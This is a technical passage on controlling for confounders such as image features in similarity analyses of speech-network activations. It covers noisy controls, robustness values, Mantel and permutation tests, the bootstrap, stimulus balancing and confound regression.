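Image features can reflect an object's category as well as its appearance. The 2017 model of Chrupała and colleagues used features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by category. Such a network learns to give similar features to photographs with the same label, so two photographs of dogs may have similar features even if the dogs' colour, size and surroundings differ. The captions of both photographs will often contain the word "dog". Controlling for the features therefore removes some similarity that comes from shared nouns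 as well as from shared appearance.

Removing too much is even more of a problem when the linguistic similarity being tested is similarity in meaning. In the same study, Chrupała and colleagues correlated activation similarity with people's ratings of how closely two sentences were related. If they had controlled for image features, they would have removed much of the meaning that the ratings measure. A low score would then show only that the layer encodes little meaning beyond object categories.

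The features were also the speech network's training target, so any information about words that helped the network find the photograph will tend to correlate with the control. The regression removes much of this information and leaves information that training did not need.

Using features from an unrelated image network would reduce this problem. But the original features best capture what the speech network could have learned about pictures in training, so replacing them makes residual confounding more likely, and no choice of features avoids both risks.

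Removing too little usually leaves the score too high, while removing too much usually makes it too low. Removing too much is therefore unlikely to explain the positive result in the 2020 study, where residual confounding and shared words are more serious concerns. If a study finds that nothing remains after the control, controlling for the image features may have removed linguistic information too.

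### Improving the control

One way to reduce noise is to average several measures of visual similarity. In the earlier example, a single measure with reliability 0.5 left a spurious partial correlation of 0.138. Averaging two such measures with independent errors would raise the reliability to 0.67 and reduce the partial correlation to 0.097, and averaging four would reduce it to 0.061. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because image networks trained on the same labelled photographs tend to make the same errors.

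For curved relationships, the analyst can add powers of visual similarity to both regressions, or divide the pairs into groups by visual similarity and estimate a separate mean for each. Ten equal groups would completely remove the jump in the earlier example. Both methods add weights, which makes it easier to fit noise, so the analyst should measure the errors on held-out captions. A more flexible regression still can't account for visual content missing from the features.

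Westfall and Yarkoni recommend latent-variable models, which treat each measurement as a noisy version of a quantity that nobody observes directly. With several measures of the same quantity, the model can estimate their reliability. With only one, the analyst assumes a range of reliabilities and checks when the conclusion changes. For a single noisy control with reliability $\rho$, the corrected partial correlation is

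$$\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}/\rho}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2/\rho)(1-r_{YZ}^2/\rho)}}.$$

In the worked example from the section on partial R², the measured correlations were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, and the partial correlation was 0.355. The correction changes it as follows:

| Assumed reliability of visual similarity | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.355 |
| 0.80 | 0.302 |
| 0.60 | 0.185 |
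| 0.50 | 0.046 |
| 0.48 | 0 |

The result holds as long as the measure of visual similarity has a reliability above 0.48. One can estimate the reliability by computing visual similarity with two different image networks and correlating the results. If both measures are equally good and their errors are independent, this correlation equals the reliability. If they share errors, the correlation will overestimate it.

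Westfall and Yarkoni applied this kind of check to the agreeableness scales from two personality questionnaires that 604 people had completed. In an ordinary regression, each scale appeared to predict drug use after controlling for the other, but the latent-variable model supported this only if both scales had a reliability of at least 0.92. The scales' estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

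The correction also makes true effects harder to detect. In simulations with a strong confounder, Westfall and Yarkoni needed about 200 observations to detect a partial correlation of 0.2 in 80% of runs when the confounder had no measurement error. They needed about 400 at a reliability of 0.8 and 2,300 at 0.4. The correction assumes that the errors are random, so it can't account for image features that consistently leave out actions or numbers.

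### Sensitivity analysis

No analyst can measure every possible confounder, but it is possible to calculate how strong a missing one would need to be. Cinelli and Hazlett do this with partial R². Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation that a missing confounder would have to explain, in both the predictor and the outcome, to reduce the estimated relationship to zero. If $R^2$ is the partial R² of activation similarity and $f^2=R^2/(1-R^2)$, the robustness value is

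$$RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right).$$

In the worked example, the partial R² is 0.126, so $f^2$ is 0.144 and the robustness value is 0.31. A missing confounder could eliminate the result if it explained 31% of the variation in activation similarity that visual similarity leaves unexplained, and 31% of the variation in phoneme similarity that visual and activation similarity together leave unexplained. A confounder that explained less than 31% of each would be too weak to eliminate it.

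A confounder can also make up for a weak link to activation similarity with a strong link to phoneme similarity, or the reverse. If it explained 20% of the remaining variation in activation similarity, it would need to explain 58% of the remaining variation in phoneme similarity. If it explained all the remaining variation in phoneme similarity, it would need to explain only 12.6% of that in activation similarity, which is the partial R².

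The noisy control described earlier shows why the confounder's relationships with both activation similarity and phoneme similarity matter. It left a spurious partial correlation of 0.138, which has a robustness value of 0.13. The part of visual similarity that the features missed explains 22% of the remaining variation in activation similarity but only 7% of that in phoneme similarity, which together are just enough to produce the entire correlation.

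The robustness value of an estimate, unlike its statistical significance, doesn't depend on the number of observations. Cinelli and Hazlett give the example of a confounder whose relationship with the predictor has a $t$ of 200. With 100 degrees of freedom (roughly, observations minus weights), the confounder explains over 99% of the remaining variation in the predictor, but with 10 million it explains less than 0.5%. So a large $t$ from half a million caption pairs doesn't by itself show that an estimate is robust to confounding.

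In *sensemakr*, a tutorial for the accompanying software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain that the method also covers several confounders acting together, including ones with nonlinear effects. It can also account for a measured control that the analyst entered in the wrong form. In each case, the analyst only needs to consider how much variation the missing terms could explain in total.

Comparing the missing confounder with a measured one can help show how much it could change the result. In the worked example, suppose a second confounder had the same correlations as visual similarity, 0.60 with activations and 0.40 with phonemes, but was unrelated to visual similarity. Controlling for both would reduce the partial correlation from 0.355 to 0.046, nearly eliminating it.

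Such comparisons can mislead if the analyst takes a measured variable's strength directly from the regression. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a predictor with no effect on the outcome and two independent confounders of equal strength. Leaving out one confounder gave an estimated effect of 0.5. An analyst who judged the omitted confounder by the apparent strength of the measured one would conclude that it could lower the estimate only to 0.31, when the true effect was zero. One reason is that the predictor is a collider of the two confounders, so including it in the regression distorts their apparent strength. Their corrected bound gives the right answer.

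They decline to set a threshold for a safe robustness value, because what counts as safe depends on which confounders are plausible. For the speech network, a value of 0.31 would be reassuring about speaker identity, which should be almost unrelated to phoneme similarity. It would be much less reassuring about word overlap, which could easily explain more than 31% of the remaining variation in both similarities.

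## Testing significance when pairs share stimuli

An ordinary significance test for a correlation assumes that the observations are independent. In RSA the observations are pairs of captions, and pairs that share a caption are not independent. A thousand captions give 499,500 pairs, and each caption appears in 999 of them. If loud background noise makes one recording's activations unlike any other caption's, all 999 of its activation similarities will be low.

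The effect on the test can be calculated. Let $\rho_X$ be the correlation between the activation similarities of two pairs that share a caption, and let $\rho_Y$ be the same for phoneme similarities. Each pair shares a caption with $2(n-2)$ other pairs. If activations and phonemes are unrelated, and pairs without a common caption are independent, the standard error of the correlation between X and Y (how much it typically varies between samples of captions) is about

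$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+2(n-2)\,\rho_X\,\rho_Y}{n(n-1)/2}}.$$

An ordinary test leaves out the term with $\rho_X\rho_Y$. For a thousand captions, it uses a standard error of 0.0014. If $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are both 0.3, the true standard error is 0.019, and a test at the 5% level will report a significant correlation about 88% of the time when none exists. If both are only 0.1, the rate is still 67%. *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions* (Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders, 2007) cites earlier simulations consistent with these figures, in which moderate dependence often pushed the error rate above 50%.

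The inflation depends on the product of $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$, so it disappears if either is zero. Shared captions therefore cause inflation only when they affect both kinds of similarity.

### Using each caption once

The simplest solution is to put each caption in only one pair. Chrupała and colleagues describe this procedure for RSA on single time steps, where computing every possible pair would also take too long. They add that when stimuli appear in more than one pair, the distribution of scores changes with the number of stimuli.

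A thousand captions give 500 such pairs. Ordinary tests and confidence intervals then apply, and the standard error for a true correlation of zero is $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. In the worked example, where the partial correlation between activations and phonemes was 0.355, the 95% interval would run from 0.28 to 0.43.

Using separate pairs reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real relationship. With 500 separate pairs, a correlation must be about 0.125 to reach significance in 80% of samples. With all 499,500 pairs and the correct standard error of 0.019, it would need to be only 0.053. Matching that precision with separate pairs would require about 5,500 captions, which is feasible for a large collection but not for a small experiment.

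The result also depends on which captions happen to form pairs. Analysts should fix the pairing before seeing any results, because trying several pairings and keeping the best would invalidate the test.

### The Mantel test

The Mantel test uses all the pairs and finds out by shuffling how large a correlation could arise by chance. As Dekker and colleagues recount, the statistician Nathan Mantel proposed it in 1967 to test whether cases of a disease cluster geographically. For captions, it works as follows:

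1. Arrange the activation similarities in a square matrix with one row and one column per caption, and do the same for the phoneme similarities.
2. Compute the correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair once.
3. Shuffle the order of the captions in one matrix, moving each caption's row and column together.
4. Compute the correlation again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, typically 1,000 or 10,000 times.
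6. Take as the p-value the share of arrangements, including the original one, whose correlation is at least as large as the original.

A small example shows why the shuffle must move whole captions. Caption D below has low activation similarity to each of the others:

| Pair | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After exchanging A and D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

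After the exchange, A has the three low values. One caption is still unlike all the others, so the dependence between pairs remains. Shuffling the six values individually would scatter the low ones across different captions and make the chance correlations look too small.

In neuroscience, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* includes this test under the name stimulus-label randomization. By default, the toolbox instead tests whether a result is consistent across at least 12 human subjects. A study of one trained network has no such group, so stimulus-label randomization is the natural choice. The conclusion applies only to that network, not to other training runs.

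### Adding the confounder

The partial Mantel test replaces the raw correlation with the partial correlation given a third matrix, here visual similarity. Multiple regression on distance matrices extends this to several confounders. In both cases the analyst must decide what to shuffle, and each choice tests a different hypothesis or does so with a different weakness:

| What the analyst shuffles | Null hypothesis | Weakness |
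|---|---|---|
| Phoneme similarities (Y) | Phonemes are unrelated to activations and pictures taken together | Pictures and phonemes usually do correlate, so this hypothesis is false from the start |
| Activation similarities (X) | Phonemes are unrelated to activations but may follow the pictures | The shuffle also breaks the link between activations and pictures |
| Residuals of Y after regression on Z | Activations add nothing once pictures are in the regression | Only approximate with few captions |
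| Residuals of X after regression on Z | The same | The same |

The Freedman–Lane method shuffles the residuals of Y. The analyst regresses phoneme similarity on visual similarity, shuffles the residuals by caption, and adds them back to the predictions. The resulting artificial phoneme similarities still depend on visual similarity but are otherwise unrelated to activation similarity. The analyst then computes their partial correlation with activation similarity, and repeats the process to find the range of partial correlations that chance produces. Dekker and colleagues introduced double semi-partialing, which shuffles the residuals of X instead.

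They compared five methods on simulated 10 × 10 matrices in which X and Y were related only through Z, with a target false positive rate of 10%. When the test statistic was the regression weight of X and the confounding was strong, shuffling raw X almost always produced a false positive. Shuffling raw Y almost never did, but it would make real effects hard to detect. When they used the $t$ statistic, which ranks results the same way as the partial correlation, all five methods had false positive rates close to 10% for normally distributed data.

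The weight depends on how strongly X and Z correlate, and shuffling X removes that correlation. In the worked example, X and Z correlate at 0.60, so the shuffled weights would vary only $\sqrt{1-0.60^2}=0.8$ times as much as they should. A test at the 5% level would then give false positives about 12% of the time. The partial correlation already adjusts for this.

Even the two residual methods gave too many false positives when the simulated values were strongly skewed and the confounder alone produced a correlation above 0.30 between X and Y. Caption similarities may well be skewed because most pairs describe unrelated scenes and a few are nearly identical, so analysts should check their distribution.

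According to the manual page *Mantel and Partial Mantel Tests for Dissimilarity Matrices*, the partial Mantel function in vegan, a statistics package popular in ecology, shuffles only the first matrix the user supplies, which may not be what the analyst expects. The function also accepts rank correlations, but according to the manual, the partial correlations will then probably be wrong.

### Confidence intervals from resampled captions

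Shuffling a matrix shows what results to expect if there is no relationship. Analysts can get a confidence interval for the relationship itself with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the captions with replacement and reruns the whole analysis, including the regressions, each time. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Because the draws are with replacement, some captions appear more than once, and the new matrices contain pairs made up of a caption and its own copy. Both X and Y equal 1 for these self-pairs. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) excludes them. With a thousand captions, only about one pair in a thousand is a self-pair, but such extreme values have a large influence on the correlation. Suppose a similarity of 1 lies five standard deviations above the mean for activations and nine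 above it for phonemes. Keeping the self-pairs would then turn a correlation of 0 into about 0.04 with a thousand captions, and into about 0.5 with 40.

Schütt and colleagues tested the bootstrap on simulated brain scans, for which they knew how much the results varied between samples of stimuli. Its estimates of this variation were accurate with 40 or more stimuli, but with fewer they were too large, which makes the test overly cautious.

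In the same study, the researchers built two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then simulated experiments that used only some of those stimuli. Tests that accounted for variation between subjects but not between stimuli wrongly favoured one model in up to 60% of experiments, and adding subjects made the problem worse. Retraining a speech network many times and testing every copy on the same captions carries the same risk.

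An analyst who wants to generalize to both new captions and new training runs can resample both. But doing this naively counts the random noise in the measurements three times. Schütt and colleagues correct the estimate by combining three bootstraps:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{captions}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}.$$

For example, suppose the true variance is 7, with 1 from training runs, 4 from captions and 2 from noise. Resampling runs alone gives an estimate of 3, resampling captions alone gives 6, and resampling both gives 11. The correction gives $2(3+6)-11=7$, which is the true variance.

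The controlled analysis should report an interval for the signed partial correlation. Partial R² is never negative when computed on the pairs used to fit the model, so its interval can lie entirely above zero even if activations add nothing.

### When shuffling destroys too much

The Mantel test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, every order of the captions is equally likely. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2012) show what happens when this assumption fails by simulating two unrelated variables on a map. Each variable was autocorrelated, meaning that nearby places had similar values, as with temperature or altitude. They created 200 data sets for each condition, with either 50 or 200 sites, and shuffled each data set 10,000 times.

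Without autocorrelation, the tests worked well. With the strongest autocorrelation, a test at the 5% level gave false positives in 25% to 40% of data sets with 50 sites, and in up to 55% with 200. Adding geographical distance as a third matrix in a partial Mantel test hardly helped. Four ways of shuffling gave nearly identical results. In a more realistic simulation, based on altitude and the spread of a parasitic worm at 196 sites in Cameroon, the false positive rate was 27.5%.

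Even in the worst condition, the partial correlations averaged only 0.005. But they varied much more between data sets than the shuffled values did, because shuffling one variable destroys its geographical pattern. The test therefore compares a correlation between two smooth maps with correlations between a smooth map and random noise. Regressing on distance does not solve this problem, because a straight line captures little of the pattern.

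This is consistent with the good results of Dekker and colleagues, who simulated a different kind of dependence. In their data, some objects had generally higher values than others. Shuffling preserves that pattern, but not a map in which particular objects are close to each other.

Captions cluster by the kind of scene they describe, such as beaches or dogs. Both activations and phoneme strings may follow these clusters. If so, a thousand captions that cover a few dozen kinds of scene contain less independent information than a thousand unrelated captions would, and an ordinary Mantel test does not account for this.

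Defenders of the Mantel test argue that it suits questions about distances themselves. Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods*, distinguish variables measured on single objects, such as weight, from those that exist only between two objects, such as the difficulty of travelling between two places. For each kind of variable, they simulated a correlation of 0.5 among 25 objects. When they imposed the correlation on single-object measurements and then converted these to distances, the Mantel correlation averaged 0.14 and the test detected it 47% of the time. When they imposed it directly on the distances, the Mantel correlation averaged 0.47 and the test always detected it.

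The comparison gives distances an advantage, because 25 objects provide 300 distances but only 25 single measurements. It still supports the point that converting measurements to distances can hide a relationship. By this standard, the test is reasonable for phoneme-string similarity, since edit distance is defined only between two strings.

That does not answer the criticism about false positives. Guillot and Rousset reply that distances are computed from data on individual locations, so any hypothesis about the distances is also about those data. The same holds for captions, because each has its own phoneme string and activations. Quilodrán and colleagues themselves found error rates above 5% when both variables had more than slight autocorrelation. The rates were not inflated when only one did, which matches the rule for shared captions. In regressions with several explanatory matrices,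 errors became more frequent as more of the matrices were autocorrelated.

One remedy is to restrict the shuffling. Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure*, generated random data that preserved the spatial pattern of the original. This corrected the error rates in every scenario they simulated.

### Captions grouped by image and speaker

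Analysts can use the grouping in Flickr8K in the same way, since each image has five captions and each of the 183 speakers read about 219 captions on average. Even pairs with no caption in common are therefore not fully independent. For example, a pair comparing a beach caption with a dog caption will tend to have a similar value to a pair comparing different captions of the same two photographs.

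The easiest precaution is to draw one caption per image before forming pairs. This leaves up to 8,000 captions, or 4,000 separate pairs, with a standard error of about 0.016. Also using each speaker only once would leave 91 pairs and a standard error of 0.105. The speaker restriction is probably unnecessary for Flickr8K, because the speakers did not write the captions they read, so the product $\rho_X\rho_Y$ for speakers should be close to zero.

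This reasoning does not apply to every collection. In Places Audio Captions, which Chrupała also describes, 2,683 people described photographs in their own words. Each image has only one English caption, so the captions are not grouped by image, but a speaker's wording habits could affect both the phonemes and the activations.

With all five captions per image, an analyst can shuffle in several ways:

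| Shuffle | What it preserves | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images, moving their five captions together | Similarity among captions of one photograph | Activations and phonemes are unrelated |
| Captions within each image | Every caption's photograph | Activations and phonemes are unrelated among captions of the same photograph |
| Captions within each speaker | Every caption's reader | Activations and phonemes are unrelated among captions with the same reader |

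Shuffling whole images treats a beach and a mountain as interchangeable, so it does not preserve the visual similarities between scenes. Shuffling captions within each image preserves these similarities because every caption stays with its photograph. The correlations after within-image shuffling will usually centre on a positive value, since captions of similar pictures are still linguistically similar and still produce similar activity. The test is whether the original correlation exceeds these shuffled correlations.

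This version also controls for visual similarity without requiring image features or a linear relationship. The correlations of Z with X and with Y stay the same in every shuffle, so the raw and partial correlations rank the shuffles in the same order. In vegan, the "strata" option restricts shuffling to within groups. A positive result could still come from shared words or from the part of the scene that each caption describes.

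The bootstrap should also follow the grouping. The analyst draws whole images with their five captions and excludes all 25 pairs between two copies of the same image. Five of these pairs compare a caption with itself, and the other 20 would give too much weight to pairs from one photograph. Repeating the bootstrap, drawing whole speakers instead, shows whether grouping by speaker matters. If the resulting interval is clearly wider, it is safer to report.

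### What to report

A p-value alone conveys little, because half a million pairs can make a tiny correlation significant, and a valid p-value does not rule out false positives from a noisy confounder. Researchers should report:

- the raw and partial correlations, with their signs,
- a confidence interval for each, and whether it comes from separate pairs or from resampling captions, images or speakers,
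- the numbers of captions, images and speakers, as well as the number of pairs, and
- for a permutation test, the statistic, what they shuffled, any groups they shuffled within, and the number of shuffles.

Researchers should also state whether the test was one-sided. Quilodrán and colleagues note that the R package vegan counts only shuffled correlations at least as high as the observed one, so a strongly negative relationship would not appear significant. The number of shuffles sets a lower limit on the p-value. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001, however strong the relationship.

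## Balancing the stimuli or removing the confounder first

Adding visual similarity to the final regression controls for it only if the image features measure it well and the regression has the right functional form. Researchers can rely less on these two conditions by choosing captions whose sounds and pictures vary independently, or by removing the pictures' influence from the data before the main analysis.

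### Choosing captions that separate sound from picture

Suppose a researcher compares "a dog runs" with two other captions:

| Caption | Its photograph, compared with that of "a dog runs" | Phoneme similarity to "a dog runs" |
|---|---|---|
| a log burns | unrelated | 0.63 |
| a puppy races | similar | 0.30 |

If a layer copies the picture, its activity for "a dog runs" should be more similar to its activity for "a puppy races" than for "a log burns". If it stores phonemes, the opposite should be true. If it gives each word an arbitrary code, its activity for both should be equally similar to that for "a dog runs", because each shares only the word "a" with it. In ordinary captions, all three layers would give a positive correlation with phoneme similarity. With these captions, the researcher can tell them apart without image features or a straight-line fit.

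Such captions are rare in existing collections, so the researcher would usually have to write and record them. One speaker should read them all, and the set should cover many words, because a result from only a few may not generalize. This design is the best choice when new recordings are affordable. With a fixed collection, the closest substitute is to compare captions of the same photograph.

### Comparing captions of one photograph

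Each of the 8,000 photographs in Flickr8K has five captions, which form 10 pairs with a visual similarity of 1. Visual similarity doesn't vary across the resulting 80,000 pairs, so it can't produce a correlation between activation similarity and phoneme similarity.

The photographs can still influence the result in another way. People describe a dog on an empty lawn in much the same words, but they may each mention something different in a crowded market. The table shows four invented pairs for each photograph:

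| Photograph | Activation similarity | Phoneme similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 |
| Crowded market | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 |

Within each photograph, the two similarities are uncorrelated. Over all eight pairs, they correlate at 0.87 because both are higher for the lawn photograph than for the market photograph. The analyst can prevent this by subtracting each photograph's average from its pairs' values before computing the correlation.

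A positive correlation after this step could still come from shared words, caption length, or the part of the scene that each caption describes.

A weak correlation among captions of the same photograph is also hard to interpret, because those captions tend to be alike, so their phoneme similarity varies less. Suppose the correlation over all pairs is 0.50. If phoneme similarity varied half as much within photographs, and its relationship with activation similarity otherwise stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.28. A drop of this size would therefore not show that the pictures had inflated the original value.

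### Word pairs before and after visual grounding

Researchers can also compare single words that are alike in one respect and different in others. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) does this for two related speech networks. The first, wav2vec2, was trained on speech alone. The second, FaST-VGS+, started from wav2vec2's weights and was trained further on speech and on spoken captions paired with their images.

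They cut single words out of recorded audiobooks and measured the cosine similarity of four kinds of pairs:

- the same word spoken twice,
- near-homophones, whose phoneme strings differ by at most 40% of their length,
- synonyms, and
- different words from the same speaker.

They subtracted the average similarity of random pairs from each result. After visual grounding, the similarity of same-word pairs rose much more than that of the other kinds. Near-homophones became only slightly more similar, and synonyms became slightly less similar in the later layers.

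Shared words raise both activation similarity and phoneme similarity. They are a bigger concern for the 2020 result of Chrupała and colleagues if grounding mainly strengthens word identity.

Sauter and colleagues also built groups of words from recordings of a single speaker. Fourteen groups contained words that sound alike but differ in meaning, such as "assume", "astute" and "allure". Nine contained words related in meaning but different in sound, such as musical instruments. The researchers then looked for the weighted combinations of activations that best separated the groups, and computed a silhouette score. The score is near 1 when words lie much closer to their own group than to others, and near 0 when the groups overlap.

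Both speech networks separated the sound groups. For the meaning groups, the best layer of wav2vec2 scored 0.50 on concrete words and 0.54 on abstract ones, while the best layer of the visually grounded FaST-VGS+ scored only 0.21 and 0.14. Grounding instead raised the scores of the text model BERT, from 0.52 to 0.62 on concrete words and from 0.34 to 0.42 on abstract ones.

These word groups control for speaker and separate sound from meaning, which natural captions rarely do. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of images, because FaST-VGS+ also received additional training on speech. A better baseline would be a copy of wav2vec2 trained further on the same recordings without images. The scores may also be too high, because each word has 768 activations and the meaning groups contain only 117 words, so a weighted combination of activations can separate the groups partly by chance.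 Repeating the analysis with shuffled group labels would show how much of the separation is due to chance.

### Dropping data until the confounder is balanced

When researchers can't choose their stimuli in advance, they sometimes discard data until the confounder no longer correlates with the label. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, call this post hoc counterbalancing. They tested it with a classifier that predicted gender from brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, so the classifier could succeed using brain size alone.

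Brain size correlated with gender at about 0.6. Balancing brain size across genders left 117 people in one type of scan and 131 in the other. In many of the analyses, the classifier did better after balancing, though it should have done worse because it had less data and could no longer use brain size.

Simulations suggested that balancing raised accuracy by removing difficult cases. Snoek and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets and examined the one in which balancing raised accuracy most, from 59% to 80%. The classifier got 75% of the discarded cases wrong but only 20% of the retained cases. When the simulated data contained almost no real signal, accuracy stayed at chance, so balancing inflated existing effects but did not create new ones.

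Snoek and colleagues regard the increase as a bias. It is misleading as an estimate for the original population, but a balanced sample is reasonable for researchers who want to know what would happen if the label and the confounder were unrelated. In their 2018 preprint, Snoek and colleagues extend the criticism to studies that balance their samples in advance, while the abstract of the published version mentions only post hoc counterbalancing.

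Discarding caption pairs to balance the data has little advantage if the relationships are linear. Selecting pairs by their phoneme and visual similarity does not change the weights in a regression that predicts activation similarity from both, so the analyst can estimate them from all the pairs. Balancing is more useful when we don't know the shape of visual similarity's effect. The analyst should then choose the pairs without looking at the activations and report how many remain.

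*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) proposes balancing only the test data. The model trains on the remaining, confounded data and may learn to use the confounder, but this cannot help it on test data where the confounder and the label are unrelated. In a study of 608 people, age and a measure of reasoning ability correlated at −0.67, and the procedure selected test sets in which the two were almost uncorrelated. Brain scans predicted reasoning ability well in ordinary test sets, but not significantly better than chance in the balanced ones (p = 0.06).

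### Subtracting visual similarity from the similarity matrix

Another option keeps all the data and removes the confounder from each similarity matrix before comparing them. Cui and colleagues use this method to compare two networks. If $K$ holds the similarities in one network's layer and $K^0$ holds the similarities of the inputs, the corrected matrix is

$$dK = K-\hat\alpha K^0,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the number that makes the squared entries of $dK$ add up to as little as possible. They correct the second network's matrix in the same way, with its own $\hat\alpha$, and then compare the two.

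For the speech network, the two matrices would be activation similarity and phoneme similarity, and $K^0$ would be visual similarity. Cui and colleagues subtract input similarity, but this network takes sound as input, so doing the same here would remove much of the phonology under study.

If both regressions include an intercept and the comparison uses Pearson's $r$, the result is exactly the partial correlation. The formula above has no intercept, which makes no difference if every matrix averages zero, but cosine similarities usually don't. For example, suppose activation, phoneme and visual similarity have means of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If activation and phoneme similarity are related only through visual similarity, and their correlations with it are the earlier 0.60 and 0.40, the partial correlation is 0, but subtracting without an intercept gives 0.16.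 The corrected version of RSA used by Cui and colleagues also differs from a partial correlation because it compares ranks in its last step.

In their experiments, an uncorrected comparison missed similarities that the corrected one detected. They tested whether 50 image networks trained on one collection of photographs were more similar to a network trained on another collection than randomized networks were to each other. They mostly used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that scores the match between two similarity matrices from 0 to 1. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, uncorrected CKA detected none of the 50 trained pairs when the networks were randomized by adding noise, and 14 when they were randomized by shuffling the weights. Corrected CKA detected all 50 in both cases. In the last two blocks, neither version detected any.

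The correction changed the sign of one correlation. Cui and colleagues adapted a multilingual text model to English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and expected it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between language similarity and how similar the adapted model stayed to the original was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. Another test measured how well similarity to a reference network predicts accuracy on distorted images, and there the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

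Subtracting first has no advantage over computing the partial correlation directly when there is only one layer and one set of labels. Subtracting is more useful when the analyst needs the corrected matrices, for example to compare many layers with each other or to plot which captions remain similar.

### Removing the picture from the activations

A classifier works with the activations for single captions, so correcting a similarity matrix is no help to it. The analyst can instead remove the confounder from each of the layer's 2,048 units, which Snoek and colleagues call confound regression. For unit $j$, the analyst predicts its activations $A_j$ from the image features $F$ and keeps the residuals:

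$$A_j^{\text{corrected}} = A_j-\hat\beta_{0j}-F\hat\beta_j.$$

The classifier then learns to predict phonemes from the corrected activations.

The analyst must estimate the weights $\hat\beta$ from the training data alone and then apply them to the test data. When Snoek and colleagues estimated them from all the brain scans, the classifier often did significantly worse than chance. In simulations where the 1,000 features contained no signal and the confounder correlated perfectly with the label, accuracy fell to 0%.

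This happens because, when the confounder and the label correlate perfectly, regressing out the confounder on the whole data set makes the average of every feature identical for the two labels. If a feature happens to be 0.1 higher for one label in 80 training cases, it must be 0.4 lower for that label in the 20 test cases for the differences to cancel ($80\times0.1=20\times0.4$). Whatever the classifier learns from the training cases is therefore wrong for the test cases.

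Estimating the weights within each training set removed this problem. Accuracy in the simulations without signal returned to chance. Gender prediction from the real scans was less accurate than without the control but still significant. Snoek and colleagues conclude that, of the methods they tested, only this one appears to control for confounders properly.

Chyzhyk and colleagues found that confound regression can fail even when its weights are estimated only from the training data. They predicted the age of 9,302 people from brain scans, with head movement as the confounder. After confound regression, the average error was 8.2 years, compared with 7.1 for models trained on shuffled ages. With balanced test sets, the error was 5.1 years, compared with 7.3 for shuffled ages, so the scans did contain information about age beyond head movement, and the regression had apparently removed some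 of it.

For Flickr8K, all five captions of a photograph should go into the same fold, since they share the same image features. The analyst should also use ridge regression, because there are 2,048 features. Even then, the correction may remove useful information about words.

Snoek and colleagues consider the distinction irrelevant for plain RSA because it has no separate training and test data. The distinction matters for RSA-regress and other methods that test their predictions on new data.

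### Traces that regression leaves behind

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* that correcting each input separately for the confounder is not enough, because a model can learn information about it that regression can't remove.

Suppose two units respond to captions of beach and street scenes as follows, with each combination equally common:

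| Scene | Possible activations of the two units |
|---|---|
| Beach | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) |
| Street | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) |

Each unit averages zero for both scenes, so regressing out scene type removes nothing. But the product of the two units is always 1 for beaches and −1 for streets. A classifier that can compute this product could identify the scene, and then predict that a beach caption contains the sounds of "beach". A linear classifier could not identify the scene here.

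Dinga and colleagues therefore propose controlling for the confounder after the model has made its predictions. For captions, the analyst could train a classifier on the original activations, record its predictions for new captions, and test how much these predictions add to the image features in predicting the true phonemes. If the image features alone explained 20% of the variation and adding the classifier's predictions raised this to 26%, the predictions would explain a further 6% of the variation. It doesn't matter how the classifier obtained its information about the pictures, as long as this comparison captures how the pictures relate to the phonemes.

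Balancing the stimuli is a better choice than confound regression when the classifier is nonlinear. Correcting the inputs with a more flexible model does not reliably remove the confounder's effect. When Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted people's income and used random forests to remove the effect of education, the prediction error fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77. They suggest that the correction may have added information about education instead of removing it.

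### Conditional probing

Researchers often train one diagnostic classifier, or probe, on a model's representations and another on a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, then subtract the baseline's score from the first. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can hide information that the baseline lacks.

Suppose a label has four equally likely values, so identifying it takes 2 bits of information. The picture supplies one bit and the activations supply the other. A probe on the picture and a probe on the activations each gain 1 bit, so the difference between them is zero, even though the activations contain exactly the information that the picture lacks.

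Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi])-\text{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0]).$$

Here $B$ is the baseline, $\phi$ is the activations, and $\mathbf 0$ is a list of zeros that replaces them. In the example, the first probe gains 2 bits and the second gains 1, so the activations add 1 bit. The comparison has the same logic as the two regressions behind partial R², but each observation is a single word or caption, not a pair.

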